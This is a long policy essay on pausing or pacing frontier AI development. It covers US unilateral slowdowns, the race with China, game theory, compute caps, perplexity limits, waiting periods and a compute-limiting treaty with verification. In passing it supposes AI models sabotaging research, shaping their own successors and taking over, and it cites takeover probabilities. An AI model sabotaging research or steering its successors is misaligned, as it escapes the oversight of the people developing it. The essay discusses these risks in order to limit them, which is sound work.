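The objection that pausing hurts safety research depends on which kind of pause the company chooses. While a company uses up its lead by slowing down, its researchers can still study some of the best models in the world, and Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A company that drops out of frontier development keeps its old models, but after a few years its researchers might need a rival's permission to study the systems that worry them most.

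## One country slows down on its own

A company that slows down voluntarily can't hold back its competitors, but a government can make every company under its laws slow down together. This also removes most of the antitrust problem, because a legal requirement isn't an agreement between rivals. The race objection then applies between countries instead of companies, because China would be free to continue.

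In August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for how the United States could slow down on its own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would prefer an agreement with China, as would most people who want a pause, but they think the United States should start alone if it has to.

### Four ways to slow American companies by law

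The options are listed roughly from easiest to hardest to set up. Lifland and colleagues would work through them in that order, but would use only one of the second and third.

1. The government temporarily forbids companies to improve their most capable models, including models they use only internally. A simple way to enforce this is to make them spend all their compute on serving customers. This is a stopgap until something better is ready.
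2. Each company must spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company check the shares, and the government adjusts them as it measures how fast models are improving.
3. Companies may use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This delays the point at which a new model could sabotage research or shape its own successor. Auditors have to judge which uses count as AI research.
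4. Independent assessors with the access of an employee estimate the chance that each company will cause a catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a legal maximum.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Under the second option, they would instead check whether the company had published the code and results from its safety share of compute, with a few exceptions, which is easier to verify. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work and have to publish it for its competitors to use.

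Lifland and colleagues like the fourth option best in theory, and their example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per company per month. They suppose that at full speed AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about 40% while America stayed ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together reach about 42%. By comparison, the US aviation regulator tolerates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

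Nobody would set the limit as high as 40% without a rival trying to catch up, and Lifland and colleagues would relax it further if China sped up. They also admit that this option is the easiest for a hostile or incompetent government to abuse, because it relies on assessors' judgement, whereas a rule about shares of compute treats every company alike.

### The race between states

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the race objection on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), which reported the remark, still wants the administration to discuss pacing with China.

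People who take the dangers of AI seriously can also make this argument. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression. Powerful AI could remove that need. If America stopped and China overtook it, the world might face the same risk of losing control of AI, with a worse government in charge if that didn't happen.

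Chinese developers may also be less careful. British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

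How soon China could overtake the US depends partly on how far behind it is. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap on cyber tasks, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had put open models six to ten months behind.

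Kimi K3 then beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, but it lagged well behind the best American models in the government tests. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against their 28.5. In 41 tasks involving a browser engine, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) were therefore premature. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. If so, copying a stronger model's answers reproduces only some of its abilities.

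Estimates of the gap also differ because people measure it differently. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in jumps, so the estimate depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or the one just below. Fitting smooth trend lines avoids some of this problem. Percentages are less useful because a few points on a benchmark could take a month or a year to gain. Stanford's AI Index, for example, put the best American model 2.7% ahead, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

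The US lead in chips is the best reason to expect the gap to last. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that Chinese chipmakers also can't make enough of the weaker chips.

But they can make enough for some purposes. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June it was among the top three models on OpenRouter, an AI marketplace. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. An American government that paused couldn't rely on all of them failing.

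### How much time an American pause would buy

In 2025, MIRI's researchers estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, took this as a reason to seek a halt that covers every country. Six months is about the size of the US lead, as one would expect if China kept going at its usual speed.

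Lifland and colleagues think Chinese progress would slow if American companies halted, because China relies so much on American models and methods. They put America's lead at four to eight months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up during a halt, which implies that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed.

A gentler slowdown would last longer but would not produce more delay. Suppose America has a six-month lead and stands still while China moves at half speed. The gap closes in 12 months, leaving American companies 12 months behind schedule. If America instead moved at half speed and China at three-quarters, the gap would take 24 months to close, but American companies would make 12 months of progress in that time and again end up 12 months behind schedule. On these assumptions, a six-month lead allows about a year of delay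 whether America stops or only slows down. Lifland and colleagues likewise expect at most a year or so of delay from domestic pacing, compared with years or even decades from an international agreement.

The estimate may have become too low since August. In November, the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to these measures. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat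 as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Chinese companies' claims about how far behind they are need some caution, because the companies have reasons to sound desperate. In January, figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) warned that China had little chance of catching up. One analyst suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, as Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported. Kimi K3 came out six months later. A year still seems a reasonable guess for how long a complete American halt could last before China caught up, and MIRI's six months is a reasonable pessimistic one.

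### How far American restraint slows China

The argument that a pause would slow China too rests on two channels, distillation and theft.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training domestic models on the output of American models (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would eventually have nothing better to copy.

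A pause on improving models would leave the existing ones on sale, and the second of the four options would even require companies to devote most of their compute to customers. Chinese companies could therefore keep distilling any model that was still ahead of their own. They would run out of better models to distill only as they caught up, so the pause's effect on distillation should do more to stop China from pulling far ahead than to stop it from catching up.

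America is also trying to cut off distillation without a pause. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which regards distillation as a widely accepted technique, reports that by May the White House had issued a memorandum against it, both houses of Congress were working on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a way to coordinate their defences. The better these defences work, the less a pause would add to any slowdown in China, and supporters can't credit the same slowdown to both.

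The point about theft is stronger. Lifland and colleagues think American companies are far from being able to keep out a major state's hackers. If so, China might steal a superhuman AI almost as soon as an American company built it, and racing would have gained America very little. A country that held its models back while it improved security could end up with a larger lead at the capability level that matters most. But this depends on companies using the time to improve security, which they might not do unless the law required it.

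### Moving the work abroad

Nora Belrose expected a Western pause to lead to illegal laboratories that rent their hardware abroad. She also expected the least cautious researchers to work for foreign companies, perhaps remotely from home.

Chinese companies have since shown that renting computing power abroad is practical. Moonshot, for example, depends on it enough to fear losing it. But the American rule against the practice suggests how a government might respond to developers that try to escape its own pause. Washington has a lot of influence over who may use advanced chips, and could try to deny them to an illegal American laboratory as it does to Chinese companies.

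The scale of a large training run is another obstacle. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the hundred thousand chips that such a run might use would cost around $3 billion. Renting costs less, but the laboratory would still need investors willing to put a great deal of money into an illegal project, and whoever rented out the chips would have to keep a very large customer secret. China would be a poor refuge, because its own companies are already short of chips. Small experiments need far less hardware, though, so a secret laboratory could still do useful work on training methods.

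Companies seem more likely to relocate their training legally. An American company could train its models in a foreign data centre unless the law also covered its operations abroad. Auditors with access to the whole business would have a decent chance of noticing this. But they couldn't stop researchers from resigning and joining a company in another country, and those who left would probably be the least worried about the risks. It's hard to guess how many would leave.

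If only one country pauses, though, relocation is a minor worry compared with the race. Dozens of Chinese companies could keep working openly, and a hidden laboratory with a small fraction of their compute would add little to the danger. Belrose's prediction would matter more if the pause also applied to China.

### When restraint is the best reply

In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Whether the country should rush also depends on how much it cares about who wins.

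Suppose a country values a future under its own leadership at 100, one under its rival's leadership at 50, one that neither dominates at 75, and extinction at zero. The table shows each value multiplied by the chance of survival, assuming that a country that rushes will win.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Country holds back | 20 | 67.5 |

If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too (50 against 20), even if it has only an even chance of winning (35 against 20). If the rival holds back, holding back is better, because the extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk outweigh the advantage of being in charge.

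Each country's best choice here depends on what the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer to cooperate. Game theorists call the countries' situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and for whom going for the stag makes sense only if the other does too. The situation is stable if both countries rush or if both hold back. John Strand, who owns an American security company, similarly argued in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

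The result depends on the numbers. If the country valued the shared future below about 56, rushing would be better whatever its rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But Carlsmith notes that two countries racing could be more dangerous than one. If a two-way race raised the risk to 80%, rushing with an even chance of winning would be worth only 15, and the country should hold back even if its rival raced.

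A country also has to guess what its rival will do. With the values in the table, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above about 63%. That requires a lot of trust between the United States and China. But the country in the lead doesn't have to choose permanently. The United States could slow down, watch how China responds, and speed up again if China raced, having lost some of its lead. It would therefore lose much less by trying restraint than the table suggests, provided it can see what Chinese laboratories are doing and resumes in time.

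The example no longer holds if the rival sees little danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 1% in every case, and otherwise shares the values in the table, would score rushing at 99 and mutual restraint at about 74. It would rush whatever the other country did, and would reject an agreement under which both slowed down. The more worried country is then limited to the outcomes in the left-hand column, where its best reply is usually to race.

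Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, since otherwise they wouldn't be so relaxed about trailing America by a year or two, and that they instead expect to win by putting slightly weaker AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If so, China's government has little reason to hold back for safety, but it also has less reason to sprint towards superintelligence during an American pause.

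Chinese officials could have the same worry about Washington. President Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

### China's response to the American calls

Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's essay of 12 September. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against both smugglers and Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

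Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Castillo and Chan (2026) add in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Guo wanted all parties to work together on AI, and that the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay.

Chinese officials objected to a slowdown combined with measures to keep China behind. They did not offer to slow down, but they did not reject limits on AI in general either. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

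China might still follow an American example for its own reasons, the first outcome Lifland and colleagues hope for. Over the past four years it has built what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models. If the leadership wanted to, regulators who already test models could also limit how fast companies improve them.

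The chip restrictions make it harder to hope that China would join an American pause. They help keep China behind, which America needs in order to pause safely on its own, but they also give Beijing grounds to see American pacing as part of the race. Lifting them to win China's trust would shorten the time America could safely pause. Tightening them in November probably added some months to that time and made China less likely to join.

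## Limits on training, waiting periods and research compute compared

How much a pause delays AI development also depends on what participants have to stop doing. Suppose one law covers every leading American developer, so that no company falls behind another by obeying it. The law could limit large training runs, the use of new models, or the share of computing power used for research. Researchers worked out versions of all three in 2026, and they expect delays ranging from a few days to about a year.

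### What companies can do without a large training run

The substitution objection is strongest against a law that stops only large pre-training runs. A company under such a law would still have its staff, chips and existing models. It could test new methods in small experiments, give an existing model more post-training, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. It could also use the model for AI research. Final training runs take only a minority of research compute, so a ban on them would leave most of it free for this other work.

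OpenAI's history suggests how far a company can get without better pre-training. In November 2026 it published a measure of its models' quality at the end of pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same, although GPT-5.2 is a far better model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and the move to step-by-step reasoning. If a pause had frozen pre-training quality at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI might have lost surprisingly little by the end of 2025.

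The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. Pre-training has also improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit on pre-training would probably hold companies back more now than in 2023.

Only some new methods can substitute for a banned training run. Developers can apply better post-training methods to current models right away, but methods that only help pre-training have to wait until the limit ends, which adds to the software overhang. Lifland worries about the resulting jump in capabilities, and also about theft, since China could use a stolen method immediately.

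### A shared limit on pre-training

The simplest limit on pre-training is a delay, like the six weeks Anthropic adopted voluntarily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a more ambitious proposal, arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures a model's "surprise" at real data, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) puts it. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

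perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce the logarithm of perplexity.

Pachocki's proposal would work roughly like this:

1. Developers measure each model's perplexity after pre-training, on text it hasn't seen.
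2. They agree on a level, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody may go beyond for now.
3. They also agree on what would let them continue. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.
4. Once they achieve that, they set the next limit.

He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

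Better methods gradually loosen a FLOP limit, because they achieve better results with the same compute. A perplexity limit avoids this problem because it applies to the result, however the company achieved it.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give the right word a one-in-four chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring per character would remove most of this distortion. A model with lower perplexity also isn't necessarily more accurate, because perplexity rises sharply when a model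 is confidently wrong.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They worry more that a company could make its score worse without making its model less capable, so auditors would have to examine training data and methods. It might sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

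They also worry about substitution. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into an AI that can take over AI research, and that this AI could then find a way to build smarter ones despite the limit. They would still welcome Pachocki's proposal, and much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. An incomplete limit does harm only if it takes the place of a better one, and they expect a first shared standard to make further limits easier to add. That seems right as long as nobody treats the perplexity limit as sufficient.

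### A waiting period before new models help with research

A waiting period lets companies train any model they like but delays their use of it. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent models from each building the next without any human understanding what is happening.

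A detailed version by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has four main steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model. It sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights.
2. This starts a clock, set at 10 days to begin with and possibly rising to 90. Until the time is up, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
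3. Training continues in the meantime.
4. When the wait ends, the company may put the checkpoint to work internally.

The rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

annawang considered blocking further training as well, but decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused methods would pile up.

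The objection that a pause deprives safety research of new models does not apply to a waiting period, because safety testers get each new model before anyone else. But companies keep all of their research compute and can keep using slightly older models. Auditors also have to monitor more than the company's own staff. As Lifland notes, people outside the company could use a model already on sale to do AI research that the company later obtains, and the company could use a competitor's model.

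### A cap on research compute, with audited disclosure

The broadest proposal limits the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would begin with a disclosure process:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model, code or data it used.
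2. **Classification.** AI tools and human reviewers decide which jobs contributed to capabilities research. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. **Publication.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something else.
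4. **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After the cap, capabilities research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%. The share for safety and other research that doesn't make models more capable rises from 4% to 11%.

The cap deals with substitution by counting almost everything that could replace a large training run, including experiments, data generation, post-training and AI systems that work on research. A company can still move compute among these uses, but the total must stay within the capped share.

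The effect of a cap on research compute depends on how capabilities research is separated from other work. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, and admit that they can't define the category precisely. Some safety projects could therefore have to compete for the capped share of compute.

The basic audit wouldn't be enough if companies were under real pressure to cheat. In the longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is a large overshoot but still far below 64%. They also want companies to report through a channel that punishes false statements, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures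 or dedicated regulation. The penalties would give executives their own reasons to make sure the figures were right.

Waiting periods would need much of the same auditing. An inspector checking that nobody is using a restricted model has to account for all of the company's chips, including those that supposedly serve customers.

Under a cap, safety research can also gain compute without any cut to capabilities research if customers give up some of theirs. Gan (2026) built an economic model of this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the main case, moving compute from customers to safety early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that a cap which nearly triples the customers' share, as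 in Larsen and Dean's example, wastes much of its potential to reduce risk. However, the regulator in Gan's model faces a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out the long delays that many supporters of a pause want.

All three limits let something build up that could speed progress later. A perplexity limit leaves unused methods, a waiting period leaves finished models that are not yet in use, and a cap leaves chips that a company could move from customers back to research. Larsen and colleagues accept this but argue that such an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. The cap has an advantage because thieves can copy methods and models much more easily than they can steal a data centre's hardware.

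### How much delay each limit would cause

The AI Futures Project estimated the delays with its own simulation. All the figures in the table are rough.

| Limit | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
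| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI |

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. A waiting period has more effect the longer it lasts. It applies again to each new AI model, and it slows research more as AI does more of the work. For the 60- to 90-day figures, Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

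The simulation, called the AI Futures Model, tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the methods. As effective compute grows, AI systems get better at writing code and choosing which experiments to run. This speeds up research, which in turn makes effective compute grow faster. The modellers run the simulation with and without a restriction and compare when each milestone arrives.

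Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have to estimate how much effective compute each milestone needs. They first relied on time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say this method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI already speeds up software engineers.

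In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect full automation of AI research during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising.

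Changing one assumption can move the dates by more than any of these policies would. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the model to treat judging whether a result that looks good on a test has real value as a part of research judgement that is hard for AI to learn. With the original assumption, this version predicts the automation of nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If AI improves at that kind of judgement only a sixth as fast, the date becomes February 2029, a delay of 20 months, compared with about 12 for the strictest policy in the table.

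The figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, so the ranking in the table is more believable than the individual numbers. The ranking follows from how much of the research process each limit affects.

The modellers are also not neutral. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, so it might be inclined to find that gentler measures achieve little. But it is equally critical of its own proposed cap. Larsen and Dean call the resulting year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

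### Whether compute or labour holds back AI research

An independent model makes progress depend entirely on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start with two equations:

- Y = F(A × C). The time horizon Y depends on training compute C, multiplied by the quality of the methods A.
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Methods improve faster when there is more compute for experiments, E. The constant β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as methods improve, and λ for how much extra experiments help.

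In this model, methods eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If experiments and training keep the same shares of total research compute, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the total. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so it would instead double about every 14 months.

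Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. A single slope linking compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The relationship seemed to flatten slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

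For a cap, their model's estimate is close to the AI Futures Project's. Cutting research's share of the company's compute from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3. Research compute then grows in step with the company's total. If that total grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate ronbodkin uses, research compute returns to its old level after about 17 months, and later milestones would be delayed by roughly that long.

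The two models disagree completely about a waiting period. Whitfill and colleagues leave both human and AI labour out of their main equations, so in their main model a rule that only makes the AI researchers a little worse would cause no delay. They also explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve methods ever faster without needing more compute. In an appendix they add human labour and find that slower growth in compute slows progress less if labour keeps growing quickly.

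Labour and compute probably both contribute to AI progress. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, which suggests that labour matters a great deal. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the true share is below half. Researchers who work faster with AI want to run more experiments, so a company has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that compute accounts for some of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that this favours restrictions on research compute.

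His calculation uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, dividing compute by 4.3 while labour stays the same would cut that rate to about 52% of its original level. A company would need 3.3 times as much research labour to make up the loss.

A company under a cap on research compute couldn't get more research labour just by running more copies of its AI researchers, because their compute counts towards the cap. But the cap wouldn't stop it from using better AI researchers as soon as they were ready, which is a good reason to combine the cap with a waiting period.

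### Blocking internal use instead of capping compute

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, would rather block companies from using risky models internally than move their compute elsewhere. He mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments determine whether a company may use a new model internally.

A waiting period targets the step that could start a runaway process, an AI helping to build its successor. It can also be easier to audit than a cap on research compute. If staff may use a new model only for safety testing, an inspector mainly needs to know which model is running and whether the tests are genuine, while a cap requires judging the purpose of every research project in the company.

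Hubinger's version, however, shares the difficulties of risk assessment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Blocking a model also doesn't stop thieves from stealing new methods before anyone builds or uses the model. A fixed waiting period avoids the need for auditors' judgements, because the company has to wait however good its arguments are, but it doesn't prevent theft.

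Lifland and Dean, writing as elifland and romeo (2026), reply to Hubinger in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They judge compute caps to be about as good as limits on internal use, or slightly better. They have been promoting a cap, but they hold this view loosely. Ideally, they would have both, because a cap slows research immediately while limits on internal use have more lasting benefits. If one is much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

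A company could adopt a short waiting period tomorrow without sacrificing much. The cap is a much larger sacrifice, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States can delay for only about a year before China catches up. Larsen and Dean want to use that year to set up a more durable policy, and both of the options they name are international agreements.

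## A treaty that limits computing power but leaves research free

The United States could pause alone for only about a year, because China would then catch up. A treaty that also bound China would remove that deadline. Compute is an obvious thing for such a treaty to limit, because it is easier to monitor than research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version called the Compute Pause Button. Joep Meindertsma, a co-author, founded PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause.

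### What the Pause Button would restrict

The treaty would ban training runs above a certain number of FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't settle on a ceiling, but they mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulators often discuss. That is about a tenth of what the largest runs probably used in 2025. They would control compute at four points:

- At chip factories, governments would set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Chipmakers would report their output, and an international register would track the machines they need.
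- When chips are sold, the buyer would need a licence, and a registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Cloud companies would check the identity and plans of anyone renting a lot of compute.
- The chips themselves would count their operations and stop when they had used up a licensed budget. Other devices could limit how many chips work together, or keep a finished model encrypted until an overseer released it.
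- At data centres, auditors would check the logs and make surprise visits.

A new international body, modelled on the agencies that inspect nuclear sites and chemical plants, would set the ceiling and coordinate inspections. National regulators would issue licences, fine companies and seize undeclared chips. If a government broke the rules, the others could cut off its supply of chips, chipmaking tools and software updates. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the nuclear agency has struggled with powerful or determined states such as North Korea.

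The proposal does not limit research. Anyone could invent a better training method, publish it and test it in a run below the ceiling. Production quotas would leave less compute for experiments, but only as a side effect.

### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Koopmanschap has since worked with Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory on how to enforce such treaties. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors have to track new chips, find existing ones, and make sure that known chips aren't being used for forbidden training.

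New chips are the easiest to control, since they depend on TSMC, ASML and three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to be a realistic worry at present.

Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips belong to companies it can name. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips, though a government with access to company records could presumably find many more.

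Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power around 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, a fairly typical speed in training, these chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. So satellites alone could barely enforce the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

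Inspectors also have to tell training from inference, because companies could go on running their existing models. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of bookkeeping for this:

1. A data centre records every job that its chips do.
2. Inspectors run some of the jobs again, in a facility that both sides trust, to see whether the records are true.
3. The owner shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

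Records of chip use would have to be very accurate. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out a run of that size.

Limiting the connections between chips is less demanding. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world, so the group could serve customers but would be little use in a large training run. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has found a way to train models about as well with roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

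The table combines the development times that Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 and 2025.

| Method | Time needed to develop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | None | Needs access to the site |
| Production and sales records | None | Misses smuggled chips |
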